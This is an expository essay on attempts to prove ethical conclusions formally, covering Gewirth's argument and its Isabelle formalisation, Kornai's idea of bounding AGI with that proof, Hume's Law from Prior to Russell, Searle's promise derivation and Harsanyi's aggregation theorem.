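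Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book-length defence of Gewirth, replies to all of this in *Williams’ False Dilemma*. On Beyleveld's account, I claim a right to freedom because any purpose gives me reason to want it, not because I want it. The same isn't true of my particular projects. I also can't treat interference as neither permitted nor forbidden, because that would allow me not to oppose it, and as an agent I am committed to opposing it.

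Beyleveld's answer to the point about other people's reasons is more elaborate. It concerns two agents called Albert and Brenda, and in simplified form it goes like this:

1. Albert must accept that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being, unless he is willing to lose them.
2. He must accept this simply because he is an agent. So his being an agent gives his will the final say over what happens to him.
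3. Brenda must accept the same about herself, for the same reason.
4. So Albert must accept that Brenda's will has the final say over what happens to her.
5. If he interferes with her against her will, he puts his own will above hers, which contradicts 4.

Beyleveld considers the objection that an earthquake could also prevent Brenda from defending herself. We would then say that she no longer had to defend herself, and Albert could say the same after attacking her. Beyleveld replies that an earthquake has no will. Albert would have to hold both that what Brenda ought to do depends on her will alone and that it depends on his, which is incoherent.

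However, "the final say" first means that nobody else's wishes affect what Albert has reason to do for his own purposes, and later means that nobody may override him. A chess player can agree, without contradicting herself, that her opponent ought to protect his king and that only he decides how, while still trying to trap it. Christine Korsgaard likewise objects that Gewirth treats reasons as private to each agent. Beyleveld calls this reading unfounded and holds that the commitment comes from understanding what it is to be an agent. But the chess player understands that she and her opponent are both agents, so step 5 of Gewirth's argument still lacks a proof.

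### From one agent's right to everyone's

Williams himself accepts that the final generalisation follows if I must claim a right. If being an agent is enough to give me the right, it is enough to give you the right too. But I might base my claim on something other than being an agent. A highly intelligent agent might say that it has rights because of its intelligence, and that the rest of us are not intelligent enough to have them. Richard Friedman raised the same problem using merit as the basis for the claim.

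Gewirth replies with another contradiction. If I say I have the rights only because I am intelligent, I must accept that I would not have them if I weren't. But I would still be an agent, and every agent must claim these rights. So I can't make them depend on my intelligence. Beyleveld calls this the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency.

It works less well against an agent who says that everyone has the basic rights but that superior intelligence brings extra ones. This agent can accept that it would lose the extra rights if it were stupid, because nothing in the argument requires every agent to claim them. Beyleveld's version does limit what such an agent can do. In *Williams' False Dilemma*, agents may keep any commitments that are consistent with the ones they can't avoid. So if the rest of the argument holds, superior intelligence could never justify enslaving anyone, though it might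 still settle who goes first when two agents have equally urgent needs.

Another problem is that Gewirth's reply shows only that being an agent is enough to make me claim the right, even if I am stupid, while his argument needs it to be enough to give me the right. Beyleveld explicitly infers the second from the first, but a superior agent could resist this inference. It could say that its stupid counterpart would have to claim a right that the counterpart didn't have, just as misleading evidence can make it rational for a juror to believe that an innocent person is guilty.

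Arval Morris objected that agency comes in degrees, so rights should too. Gewirth answered that although people's abilities vary, being someone who has purposes to fulfil is "an absolute quality, not varying in degree". He did allow for degrees below the threshold for having this quality. On his view, Karen Ann Quinlan, whom brain damage left permanently unconscious, had greatly reduced generic rights. Who has full rights therefore depends on where the threshold lies, and a far more capable agent might put it higher than we would.

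### The proof in Isabelle

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, checked the argument with Isabelle, the proof assistant that Singh later used for Kant. They needed a logic that could express both obligation and the first-person viewpoint. For obligation, they chose a deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which can express conditional obligations. The formula O⟨φ|σ⟩ means that φ ought to be the case, given σ.

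To represent the agent's viewpoint, they added David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "now". A context consists of a speaker and the world the speaker is in. A sentence is *indexically valid* if it is true in every context. For example, "I am speaking" is true whenever anyone says it, even though nobody has to speak. This suits Gewirth's method, in which each step is a claim any agent must accept about itself.

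They defined an agent as anything that acts on some purpose, and a right as follows:

RightTo a φ ≡ Oᵢ(∀b. ¬InterferesWith b (φ a))

In words, a has a right to φ if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with a's having φ. Oᵢ is the logic's operator for what ought ideally to be the case. The remaining premises went in as axioms, and Gewirth's text supplied only some of them:

| Axiom, in words | Source | Moral content |
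|---|---|---|
| Whatever someone acts to achieve is good for them | Gewirth | None |
| Whatever someone needs for a good purpose is also good for them | Gewirth | None |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth | None |
| Anyone could have freedom and well-being, and anyone could lack them | Added, because this logic has no obligations to do the impossible or the inevitable | None |
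| Whoever is an agent in one context is an agent in every context | Added | None |
| Anything possible ought to be the case, given that it is good a priori for someone | Added | Yes: it introduces the "ought" |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, from a remark of Gewirth's | Some: it extends an existing "ought" |
| Someone interferes with a thing exactly when the thing cannot happen | Added | None |

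Something is "good a priori" for a person if it is good for them in every context. The proof first shows that freedom and well-being are good a priori for me. So I ought to have them, and it ought therefore to be possible for me to have them. By the last axiom, nobody ought to interfere with my having them, which is the definition of having a right to them.

The October 2018 version proved that each agent can truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being". In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger theorem, that from every agent's standpoint *every* agent has this right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that a standard laptop checks the whole proof in under a second.

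They also used the model finder Nitpick, which searches for small imaginary situations in which a set of sentences is true. It found one for the complete set of axioms, with one individual and two possible worlds, so the axioms don't contradict each other. It also found counterexamples to "whatever is true is obligatory" and "whatever is true is necessary". The logic would have been useless if either had followed from the axioms.

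*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the problems that the software helped to find and fix in Gewirth's argument as minor. But the axiom about a priori goods contains the step that Golding and Williams reject. In the formulas, "good" is always relative to a person but "ought" is not, so the axiom lets us infer what ought to be the case from what is good for Albert. This is the same "ought" that forbids Brenda to interfere. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the obligation instrumental, but the formula doesn't tie it to Albert's purposes.

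The axiom also makes the second disputed step easy. Because it applies to every individual from every viewpoint, Albert has to accept from the start that whatever is good a priori for Brenda ought to be the case, so the formal proof doesn't need the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency. An amoralist can reject this one axiom and still accept everything Isabelle has checked.

As written in the theory file, *GewirthArgument*, the axiom also implies that everything possible is good a priori for everyone, which is far too strong. In this logic, a conditional obligation exists only if its condition can be true. For anything possible and any person, the axiom implies an obligation on the condition that the thing is good a priori for that person, so this condition must be able to be true. Whether something is good a priori doesn't vary between possible worlds, so if the condition can be true,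 it is true.

Lacking freedom and well-being is also possible, so by the same reasoning as in the proof, everyone ought to lack them and also ought to have them. Nitpick's check doesn't catch this because the logic allows conflicting obligations. The right to freedom and well-being also turns out to belong to everything, including things that aren't agents. The proof opens by assuming that I act on a purpose, but it never uses that assumption to derive the right. It takes the good purpose it needs from this axiom instead.

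Replacing the conditional obligation with an ordinary "if" fixes this. Under the revised axiom, if something is good a priori for someone, and could either happen or not, it ought to happen. Being an agent now matters, because an agent in one context is an agent in every context. An agent always has some purpose, so freedom and well-being are always good for it, and the rest of the proof works. But the revised axiom still derives what ought to be the case from what is good for one person, so an amoralist has as much reason to reject it as before.

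### Kornai's proposal for bounding AI

The Isabelle work followed up a suggestion in Kornai's *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with at least human levels of autonomy and reasoning. No such system, however clever, will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai wanted to bind AGI to the Principle of Generic Consistency in the same way, by turning Gewirth's argument into a formal proof.

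The principle would only rule out the worst outcomes. It would not tell a machine what to do in every situation or make it work for humanity's benefit, and nobody would need to list human values or know what the machine was maximising. But Kornai demands extreme reliability. He estimates that an AGI able to trigger a catastrophe would be more dangerous than natural mass extinctions if it made more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he concludes that only mathematics could guarantee such reliability.

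The proposal requires the AI to act on purposes it has chosen, reason well enough to follow the argument, recognise human beings as agents, and care enough about consistency to act on what it has proved. Kornai expects any AGI to meet the first two requirements, though he notes that a loose coalition of AIs might deny being a single "I".

Recognising other agents is difficult, since people have often denied others their rights by declaring them subhuman. Kornai suggests building this ability so deeply into the system that the system would not want to remove it, or else proving that every agent must have it. In the Isabelle version, agents do recognise one another, but only because of an axiom that anyone who is an agent from one viewpoint is an agent from all of them. The axiom doesn't help a machine work out which of the things it encounters are agents.

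Consistency is harder still. Kornai admits that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time. He also cites Robert Nozick's remark that someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can go on believing as before. The comparison with geometry fails here because squaring the circle is impossible even for a machine with no interest in geometry, while a machine can attack people even if Gewirth is right that it contradicts itself by doing so.

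Kornai answers that the more rational AIs would restrain the others. The philosopher E. J. Bond had complained that Gewirth turns wickedness into intellectual incompetence, but Kornai welcomes this, because more competent agents could then keep less competent ones in check. To secure this, he hopes for a further theorem showing that no system of logic can prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument unless it also proves the Principle of Generic Consistency. He thinks AIs that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage. He does not prove this theorem, and it would concern only what an AI can deduce, so an AI could still deduce the principle and ignore it.

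## The case that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could verify Gewirth's conclusion in Isabelle only after adding an axiom that let them infer what ought to be the case from what is good for someone. According to Hume's Law, every derivation of an ought needs some normative premise like this one. Arthur Prior refuted this simple version of the law in 1960 with an argument about tea, but logicians have since proved several more careful versions.

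### What Hume wrote

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (3.1.1), David Hume says that every moral system he has met starts with ordinary reasoning about what is or is not the case, such as proofs that God exists or observations about people. Then suddenly every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not". Hume thinks this change matters because an ought "expresses some new relation or affirmation". He wants an explanation of how anyone could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind, which he says "seems altogether inconceivable".

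Charles Pigden explains in *Hume on Is and Ought* that Hume wanted to show that nobody can prove the basic principles of morality. A proof would need either self-evident moral truths or a deduction of moral truths from self-evident non-moral truths, which Pigden says Hobbes and Spinoza had suggested. Hume believed he had already ruled out self-evident moral truths, so only the deduction was left. He doesn't prove that nobody could deduce a moral conclusion from facts alone, but the logic of his day supported him. Colin Drummond, his professor at Edinburgh, taught that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that the premises lack. On that principle, premises without an ought can't give a conclusion with one.

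Later philosophers turned the passage into a general thesis and disagreed about whether it is true. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, lists Karl Popper and R. M. Hare among those who have defended some form of it, and Philippa Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre among those who have rejected some form of it. Prior is on both lists because he defended the law in 1949 and attacked it in 1960.

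### Prior's tea-drinkers

Prior, who was a New Zealander, gave many counterexamples. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, reduces them to two short arguments. One infers an either-or sentence:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The other starts from that either-or sentence:

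1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. An either-or sentence is true if at least one half is true, and if one half of a true either-or sentence is false, the other half must be true. Hume's Law fails whether or not the either-or sentence is moral. If it is, the tea-drinking premise, which is purely factual, has entailed a moral sentence. If it isn't, two non-moral premises have entailed that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

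Putting the either-or sentence in a separate "mixed" category doesn't help. Humberstone points out in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) that the law was meant to rule out deriving a moral conclusion from entirely non-moral premises, and a mixed sentence would also be non-moral.

Still, nobody could use these arguments to find out anything about morality. They can't both be sound, because one is sound only if tea-drinking is common in England, and the other only if it isn't. If tea-drinking is not common, the either-or sentence is true only if all New Zealanders deserve shooting, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise just as much.

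Toomas Karmo made a similar point in 1988 about an example from one of his students: everything Alfie says is true, and Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere, so everyone ought to be sincere. Both premises look factual, but the first depends on morality, given the second. If the correct moral standard did not require sincerity, Alfie would have said something false, and the first premise would be false too.

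### Replacing the ought

Pigden published a repair in 1989. The inference to the either-or sentence stays valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with any other predicate. "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" also follows from the premise, so the moral half contributes nothing. The moral half does contribute to the inference from the either-or sentence, because if we put hedgehogs into that premise, it no longer follows that anyone ought to be shot.

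Pigden proved that if a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument will remain valid. So no *substantive* ought follows from premises without one, just as no substantive conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention them. Nobody would conclude from this that judgements about hedgehogs express attitudes and don't state facts, though some philosophers have drawn that conclusion about moral judgements. Pigden therefore denies that the result shows anything special about morality.

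The proof requires that "ought" not be a logical word like "not" or "all", but deontic logic treats it as one. In the usual systems, "if paying is obligatory, then paying is permitted" is a theorem, so it follows from any premise. It stops being a theorem if we replace "permitted" with "forbidden". Pigden therefore has to deny that deontic logic is really logic.

Gerhard Schurz, who published his results in the 1990s, didn't have to deny this. He kept "ought" as a logical word and proved that we can replace whatever comes within its scope without making the inference invalid. If some facts entailed a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless", they would also entail the same conclusion with "we ought to smite the godly" in its place. So we can't use an ought derived in this way to choose one action over another. But the result, as Pigden describes it, covers only logics without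 principles that connect what ought to happen with what does or can happen. Many philosophers accept one such principle, that "ought" implies "can".

### Testing sentences by changing the norms

In *Barriers to Implication* (2010), Greg Restall and Gillian Russell instead used models to define what makes a sentence normative. A model here consists of a set of possible worlds. One is the actual world, and some are ideal worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world, and "it is permitted that p" is true if p holds in at least one.

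A *shift* changes which worlds are ideal and leaves everything else the same. "Tea-drinking is common in England" depends only on the actual world, so no shift can make it false. But "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" becomes false if, after a shift, any ideal world contains a New Zealander who has not been shot.

Restall and Russell called a sentence descriptive if no shift can make it false. They called a sentence normative if *every* model in which it is true can be changed, by a shift or by adding worlds, so that the sentence becomes false. They proved that no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one. Prior's either-or sentence is neither descriptive nor normative by these definitions. A shift can make it false if tea-drinking is not common in the actual world, but neither a shift nor adding worlds can make it false if tea-drinking is common.

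Vranas raised two objections in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010). The more serious one concerns the sentence "if Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote". In standard logic it is equivalent to "either Jane is not a citizen or she ought to vote", which has the same form as Prior's sentence, so it doesn't count as normative. "Every citizen ought to vote" and "no student may cheat" don't count either. A law that doesn't cover such typical moral sentences is too weak.

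The other objection is that "A is necessary" counts as descriptive but entails "A is obligatory", since whatever holds in every possible world also holds in every ideal one. Restall and Russell's proof used a formal language that could not express necessity, so it did not cover such cases.

### Russell's theorem

Russell answered both objections in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, and developed the answer in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). She now calls a sentence normative if there is *at least one* model in which it is true and a shift that makes it false. Every other sentence is descriptive, so there is no third category. Prior's either-or sentence and the sentence about Jane both count as normative. The same test applies to a set of premises taken together. The theorem is this:

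*If a set of premises is descriptive and a conclusion is normative, the premises do not entail the conclusion, unless the conclusion is true in every shift of every model in which the premises are true.*

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that the exception does not apply. Then the premises are true in some model M, and M has a shift N in which the conclusion is false.
2. The premises are descriptive, so a shift can't make them false. They are therefore true in N as well.
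3. In N the premises are true and the conclusion is false. So the premises do not entail the conclusion.

We can apply this to Prior using a model with just two worlds. In world A, nobody shoots any New Zealanders, and in world B, somebody shoots them all. A is the actual world, and tea-drinking is common there. If B is the only ideal world, all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and if A is the only ideal world, they ought not to be. The either-or sentence is true in both cases because tea-drinking is common in A. The same holds in any model where tea-drinking is actually common, so the inference *to* the either-or sentence falls under the exception.

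Suppose that tea-drinking is not common in A. The either-or sentence is true if B is the only ideal world and false if A is. The premises of the argument for the shooting can therefore go from true to false in a shift, so they are normative, and Hume's Law doesn't apply to them.

George Mavrodes published a different counterexample in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "cannot" implies "not obliged". For example, Jones can't be in both Paris and London at noon, so he isn't obliged to be. This argument draws a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise. Russell shows that the problem remains even if denying a duty isn't really a moral claim, because the same reasoning leads to "whatever is necessary is permitted", which contains no denial.

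She thinks the argument is valid and falls under the exception. If Jones isn't in both cities in any possible world, then he isn't in both in any ideal world, whichever worlds we choose as ideal. Her logic also requires at least one ideal world, so the claim that he ought to be in both cities is false under every choice.

Russell got the idea for the exception from sentences containing "I". The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", but neither can work out which god he is. It therefore seems that no sentence containing "I" follows from sentences without it. Yet from "all gods live on mountains", either god can infer "if I am a god, I live on a mountain". That sentence is true whoever says it, and it doesn't tell either god which one he is. Russell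 proves similar results for inferences from particular cases to general claims, from the past to the future, and from how things are to how they must be. Each of these results also needs qualifying, so she doesn't think the exception to Hume's Law was invented just to save it.

However, the exception covers much more than Prior's and Mavrodes's cases. Suppose that some descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. A shift can't make the premises false, so the conclusion also stays true in every shift, and the exception applies. The exception therefore covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, and the theorem doesn't rule out any of them.

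Given the facts, the conclusions of all these arguments must be true whichever worlds are ideal, so people who agree on the facts but disagree about all of morality could still accept those conclusions. This severely restricts which moral conclusions can follow from facts. For example, suppose some descriptive premises are true in a model where deception happens in at least one possible world. If we make that world the only ideal one, the premises remain true, but it is false that one ought not to deceive. In this logic, then, descriptive premises entail that one ought not to deceive only if they entail that deceiving is impossible.

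Russell expected some critics to call the theorem trivial. In a passage Humberstone quotes, she replies that a simple proof suits Hume's Law because it was never "an esoteric mathematical view". Humberstone thinks that anyone who takes the new approach concedes Prior's original point and defends a different law. That seems right, since by Russell's own definitions the sentence about tea-drinking does entail a normative sentence.

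### Which norms are possible?

The proofs that use models let us choose the ideal worlds freely. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017), object that this takes sides in moral philosophy. They criticize the 2010 version and a similar proof by Daniel Singer, but Russell's later theorem allows the same free choice.

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, for instance, hold that some moral claims are true by virtue of the concepts involved; one example is that it is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. If they are right, a world in which people do this can't be ideal, and a model that treats such a world as ideal misrepresents what "wrong" means. But if we exclude such models, no shift can make the moral claim false, so it counts as descriptive. Whether the test sorts sentences correctly therefore depends on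 which moral theory is true.

Woods and Maguire also show how little the proof depends on ethics. If we assign each model a favourite octopus instead of a set of norms, the same reasoning proves that sentences about the favourite octopus don't follow from sentences that are independent of it. They accept a purely logical gap between "is" and "ought" but find it uninteresting because so many other subjects have a similar gap.

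Russell also concedes, about her general method, that when we change the logic, the main danger is that the classification of sentences might become "implausible or futile", not that the barrier will become false.

Pigden has a competing proof of his own, but he calls her book "brilliant" in his November 2025 review. He accepts that she has proved her version of the law and overcome the technical problems of the 2010 paper. He adds that her proof does not support the view that moral claims lack a truth value, because the same kind of proof works for claims about the future, and nobody concludes from it that claims about the future lack a truth value. He says he also has criticisms, but is withholding them until more philosophers have read the book.

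Pigden also considers an argument against the law. Many philosophers believe that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so a complete list of the non-moral facts might seem to entail the moral ones. He answers that even if the non-moral facts do determine what is right, the sentence connecting the two is not true by logic, so we can't derive one from the other by logic alone.

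### Searle's promise

John Searle tried to derive an ought that does tell someone what to do. The example in Searle (1964), *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, is a promise:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

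Searle adds a premise where a step needs one. For step 2, he adds that saying these words in the right conditions counts as making a promise, and that the conditions held. Jones was conscious, spoke English, and wasn't joking or acting in a play. These are facts about Jones and about English. Step 3 needs the premise that to promise is to place oneself under an obligation, which Searle takes to be true by definition. For step 4, he adds that someone who has undertaken an obligation has it, and for step 5, that one ought to do what one is obliged to do. For both steps, he also adds that other things are equal. He insists that the resulting "ought" is not instrumental.

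Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, attack steps 4 and 5. In Pigden's account of their objection, "other things are equal" contains a hidden moral premise. The phrase means that nothing cancels or outweighs the promise, as the needs of a relative who will starve without the money might, and deciding what outweighs a promise is a moral matter. Searle replies that if nobody has any reason to offer against paying, there is nothing to evaluate. His better reply is to move the phrase into the conclusion. "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" still contains an ought, and Pigden agrees that the derivation survives this objection.

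Step 3 is the weak one. If promises created obligations by definition, anyone who denied that they do would have misunderstood the word "promise". William Godwin denied it in 1793, and he understood the word. He argued that if what I promised is just, I ought to do it because it is just, and if it is unjust, I ought not to do it, even though I promised. Pigden finds the same idea in "The Promising Game", R. M. Hare's reply to Searle. We can know the rules of promising without accepting that they morally bind us, just as we can know the rules of chess without playing.

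Searle had tried to answer this objection in advance. He thought that whether we should have the institution of promising is a real question, but that asking within the institution whether one ought to keep promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He also considered an anthropologist who goes through the derivation and concludes only that *according to these people* Jones ought to pay. Searle answered that we can read the steps that way but don't have to, and that the argument is also valid when we read them literally.

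Pigden replies by running the same derivation with duelling. When the Duke of Wellington was Prime Minister, Lord Winchilsea publicly accused him of plotting to bring in Catholicism, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Under the rules gentlemen then followed, a valid challenge obliged Winchilsea to fight or apologise, so by Searle's reasoning he ought to have done one or the other. Few people now think a challenge creates a moral duty to fight or apologise, and many of Wellington's contemporaries already thought duelling barbaric. It follows only that Winchilsea ought to have fought or apologised *according to the rules of duelling*. Similarly, it follows only that Jones ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*.

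In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle claimed that obligations require consent, in answer to the worry that an institution could otherwise bind anyone to anything. By that standard Winchilsea had no obligation to Wellington, since he never consented to one. Pigden answers that people have often believed themselves bound without consenting, for example to their parents or to the king they were born under. Even with consent, the derivation would fail. If two people joined a duelling club and signed its rules, the rules would require them to shoot at each other when challenged, but it would hardly follow that they morally ought to.

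Searle can derive a moral duty from the rules of promising only if he adds the moral premise that we ought to do what those rules require. Most of us accept that premise, which is probably why the derivation seems to work without it.

Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, finds a related problem in Searle's later work. In the 1990s Searle came to hold that sounds count as an English sentence, or as a promise, only because a community collectively accepts them as one, and that this acceptance always creates rights and obligations. Searle also treats any statement about rights and obligations as evaluative. Tsohatzidis concludes from these views that even "Jones uttered this sentence" is evaluative, so the derivation never had a purely factual starting point.

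### Bridges made of definitions

None of these objections to Searle uses the theorems about Hume's Law, because the theorems don't conflict with his aim. They concern what follows by logic alone, while he relied on the meaning of "promise". Pigden gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". This is not valid by its logical form, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. It becomes valid when we add the premise "no bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition. Pigden calls a premise like this an analytic bridge principle.

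Hume's Law can therefore mean two things. The first is that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises by logic alone. Pigden, Schurz and Russell have proved suitably qualified versions of this claim. The second is that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises even with the help of definitions. Nobody has proved this, and it doesn't follow from the first claim.

Russell's theorem would hold even if Searle were right about promises. Suppose we allow only models in which people who have promised to pay ought to pay. "Jones promised to pay" still counts as descriptive, because no permitted shift makes it false, and "Jones ought to pay" still counts as normative, because a shift can make it false in models where he hasn't promised. The inference from the first sentence to the second is valid, but it falls under the theorem's exception. Woods and Maguire had complained that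 the earlier theorems treat Searle as someone who accepts the gap between "is" and "ought", although he set out to deny it.

On Pigden's reading, Hume accepted only the claim about logic. Hume defines virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and holds that we are obliged to do something if its neglect displeases us in a certain way. He observes that people who take a general point of view approve of keeping promises and dislike seeing them broken. Given his definitions, these facts about human feelings entail that we ought, on the whole, to keep our promises. Pigden thinks the definitions are false, because a well-informed spectator could approve of something that isn't a virtue. That objection is to Hume's account of what "virtue" means, and no theorem about logic could settle it.

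The same goes for Spinoza, who defines "good" as what we know to be useful to us, and for Morari, who counts concern for whatever one depends on as ethical cognition. If their definitions capture what the moral words mean, the proven form of Hume's Law is no obstacle to them. A critic has to attack the definitions, as G. E. Moore did with his open question argument.

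## The case for deriving ethics from openly moral axioms

Hume's Law allows proofs in ethics if at least one premise is normative. Singh and Olson worked this way when they took Kant's principle as an axiom, and economists and philosophers have taken the method much further. Its main attraction is that it shows what each premise commits us to. If a conclusion follows from four premises, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them and say which.

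### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that three modest-looking assumptions force us to measure the overall good by adding up individual utilities. They concern lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Write p ≽ᵢ q if lottery p is at least as good as lottery q for person i, and p ≽ q if it is at least as good overall. The symbol ≻ means "better than". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the assumptions roughly like this:

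1. Each person's ranking ≽ᵢ obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking ≽ obeys them too.
3. If p ≽ᵢ q for every person i, then p ≽ q. If, in addition, p ≻ᵢ q for at least one person, then p ≻ q. (Pareto)

Expected utility theory has four axioms. We can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. Roughly speaking, no outcome is infinitely better than another. Finally, if p is better than q, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third lottery doesn't change which is better. This last axiom is called independence. A ranking that obeys all four matches a scale of utilities, on which the value of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If Uᵢ(p) is the value of p on person i's scale, the theorem is that there are positive weights wᵢ such that

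p ≽ q if and only if Σ wᵢUᵢ(p) ≥ Σ wᵢUᵢ(q)

Both assumptions are openly moral. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, call the Pareto principle "ethically loaded". It rules out any good that is not good for someone, such as the glory of the state. The second assumption is moral because it restricts which lotteries can be better overall.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example of two people who like different fruit to explain why such assumptions lead to a sum and not, say, a product. Suppose Ann might get an apple and Ben might get a strawberry. Let V be the utility of an outcome on the overall scale, with V = 0 if neither gets anything.

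1. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or neither does.
2. In another, a coin toss decides whether only Ann gets hers or only Ben gets his.
3. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry. So the lotteries are equally good for each of them, and by Pareto they are equally good overall.
4. So ½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Ben).
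5. So V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Ben).

As long as Ben gets nothing, the Pareto principle requires the overall ranking to match Ann's, so V(only Ann) is Ann's utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same goes for Ben. We can add these two values because an expected value is a sum over possible outcomes, and the Pareto principle lets us turn that into a sum over people.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To make them equal, we need another moral premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This premise makes sense only if we can compare Ann's well-being with Ben's.

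### A prize for Ann or Ben

Suppose there is one prize that Ann and Ben can't share. Each has a utility of 1 with the prize and 0 without it, and the weights are equal.

| Policy | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Harsanyi's theorem implies that the three policies are equally good. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. American courts have taken a similar view. In 1841 a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

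The objection is aimed at independence. If giving the prize to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then by independence any mixture of the two is just as good as either. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, therefore drop independence for the overall ranking and assume that tossing a coin between two equally good options is better than either, if some people prefer one and some the other. Together with a weaker symmetry axiom, this leads to a different formula. In its simplest version for two people, with expected utilities a and b, the score is

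λ(a² + b²) + 2ab

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If λ were 1, the score would be (a + b)², which ranks policies exactly as the sum does. With λ = 0.5, giving the prize to Ann scores 0.5 and tossing the coin scores 0.75.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a natural lottery already distributes talents and circumstances, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal can largely accept this, because they see no need for a second lottery if the natural one has already taken place.

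Another reply is that the coin tossing would never end. Once Ann has won, the choice is again between giving her the prize and tossing a coin, so the same reasoning recommends another toss. Epstein and Segal answer that Ben has already had his chance, and that we should judge the second toss as part of the whole procedure. Suppose we toss again only if Ann wins. Ben's chance of winning is then three in four from the start, and the score is 0.5 × (1/16 + 9/16) + 2 × 3/16, or about 0.69. That is less than 0.75, so Ann should keep the prize. The drawback of this answer is that the right choice depends on the past, so two officials in otherwise identical situations ought to act differently if only one of them has already tossed a coin.

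A defender of Harsanyi could instead keep independence and count unfairness as part of the outcome. If being passed over without a draw lowers Ben's utility by 0.2, giving Ann the prize scores 0.8 and the toss scores 1, so the toss is better, as Diamond wanted. But this fits poorly with the theory's assumption that any outcome could also be certain, because nobody can be certain to lose a fair toss. The axioms would also no longer rule anything out if we could add such a loss whenever they gave an unwelcome answer.

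### Whether the theorem establishes utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that the overall good is the sum of people's well-being. Harsanyi thought he had proved this, but the economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem was only about sums of *utility*. Harsanyi's utilities come from how good various lotteries are for a person, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are proportional to well-being. Weymark had earlier made this objection more formal, and he returns to it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005).

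For example, suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann and Ben each have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases and the theorem's assumptions all hold, yet the equal outcome is better. This is the view of prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

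The same curve also makes it better for Ann to have 5 for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this connection makes the theorem important even if Sen is right. Given impartiality, anyone who thinks it wise to be cautious about one's own well-being must also care about equality between people. A utilitarian must hold that a decent life for certain is no better than an even chance of doubling its value or losing all of it, which they admit looks implausible at first.

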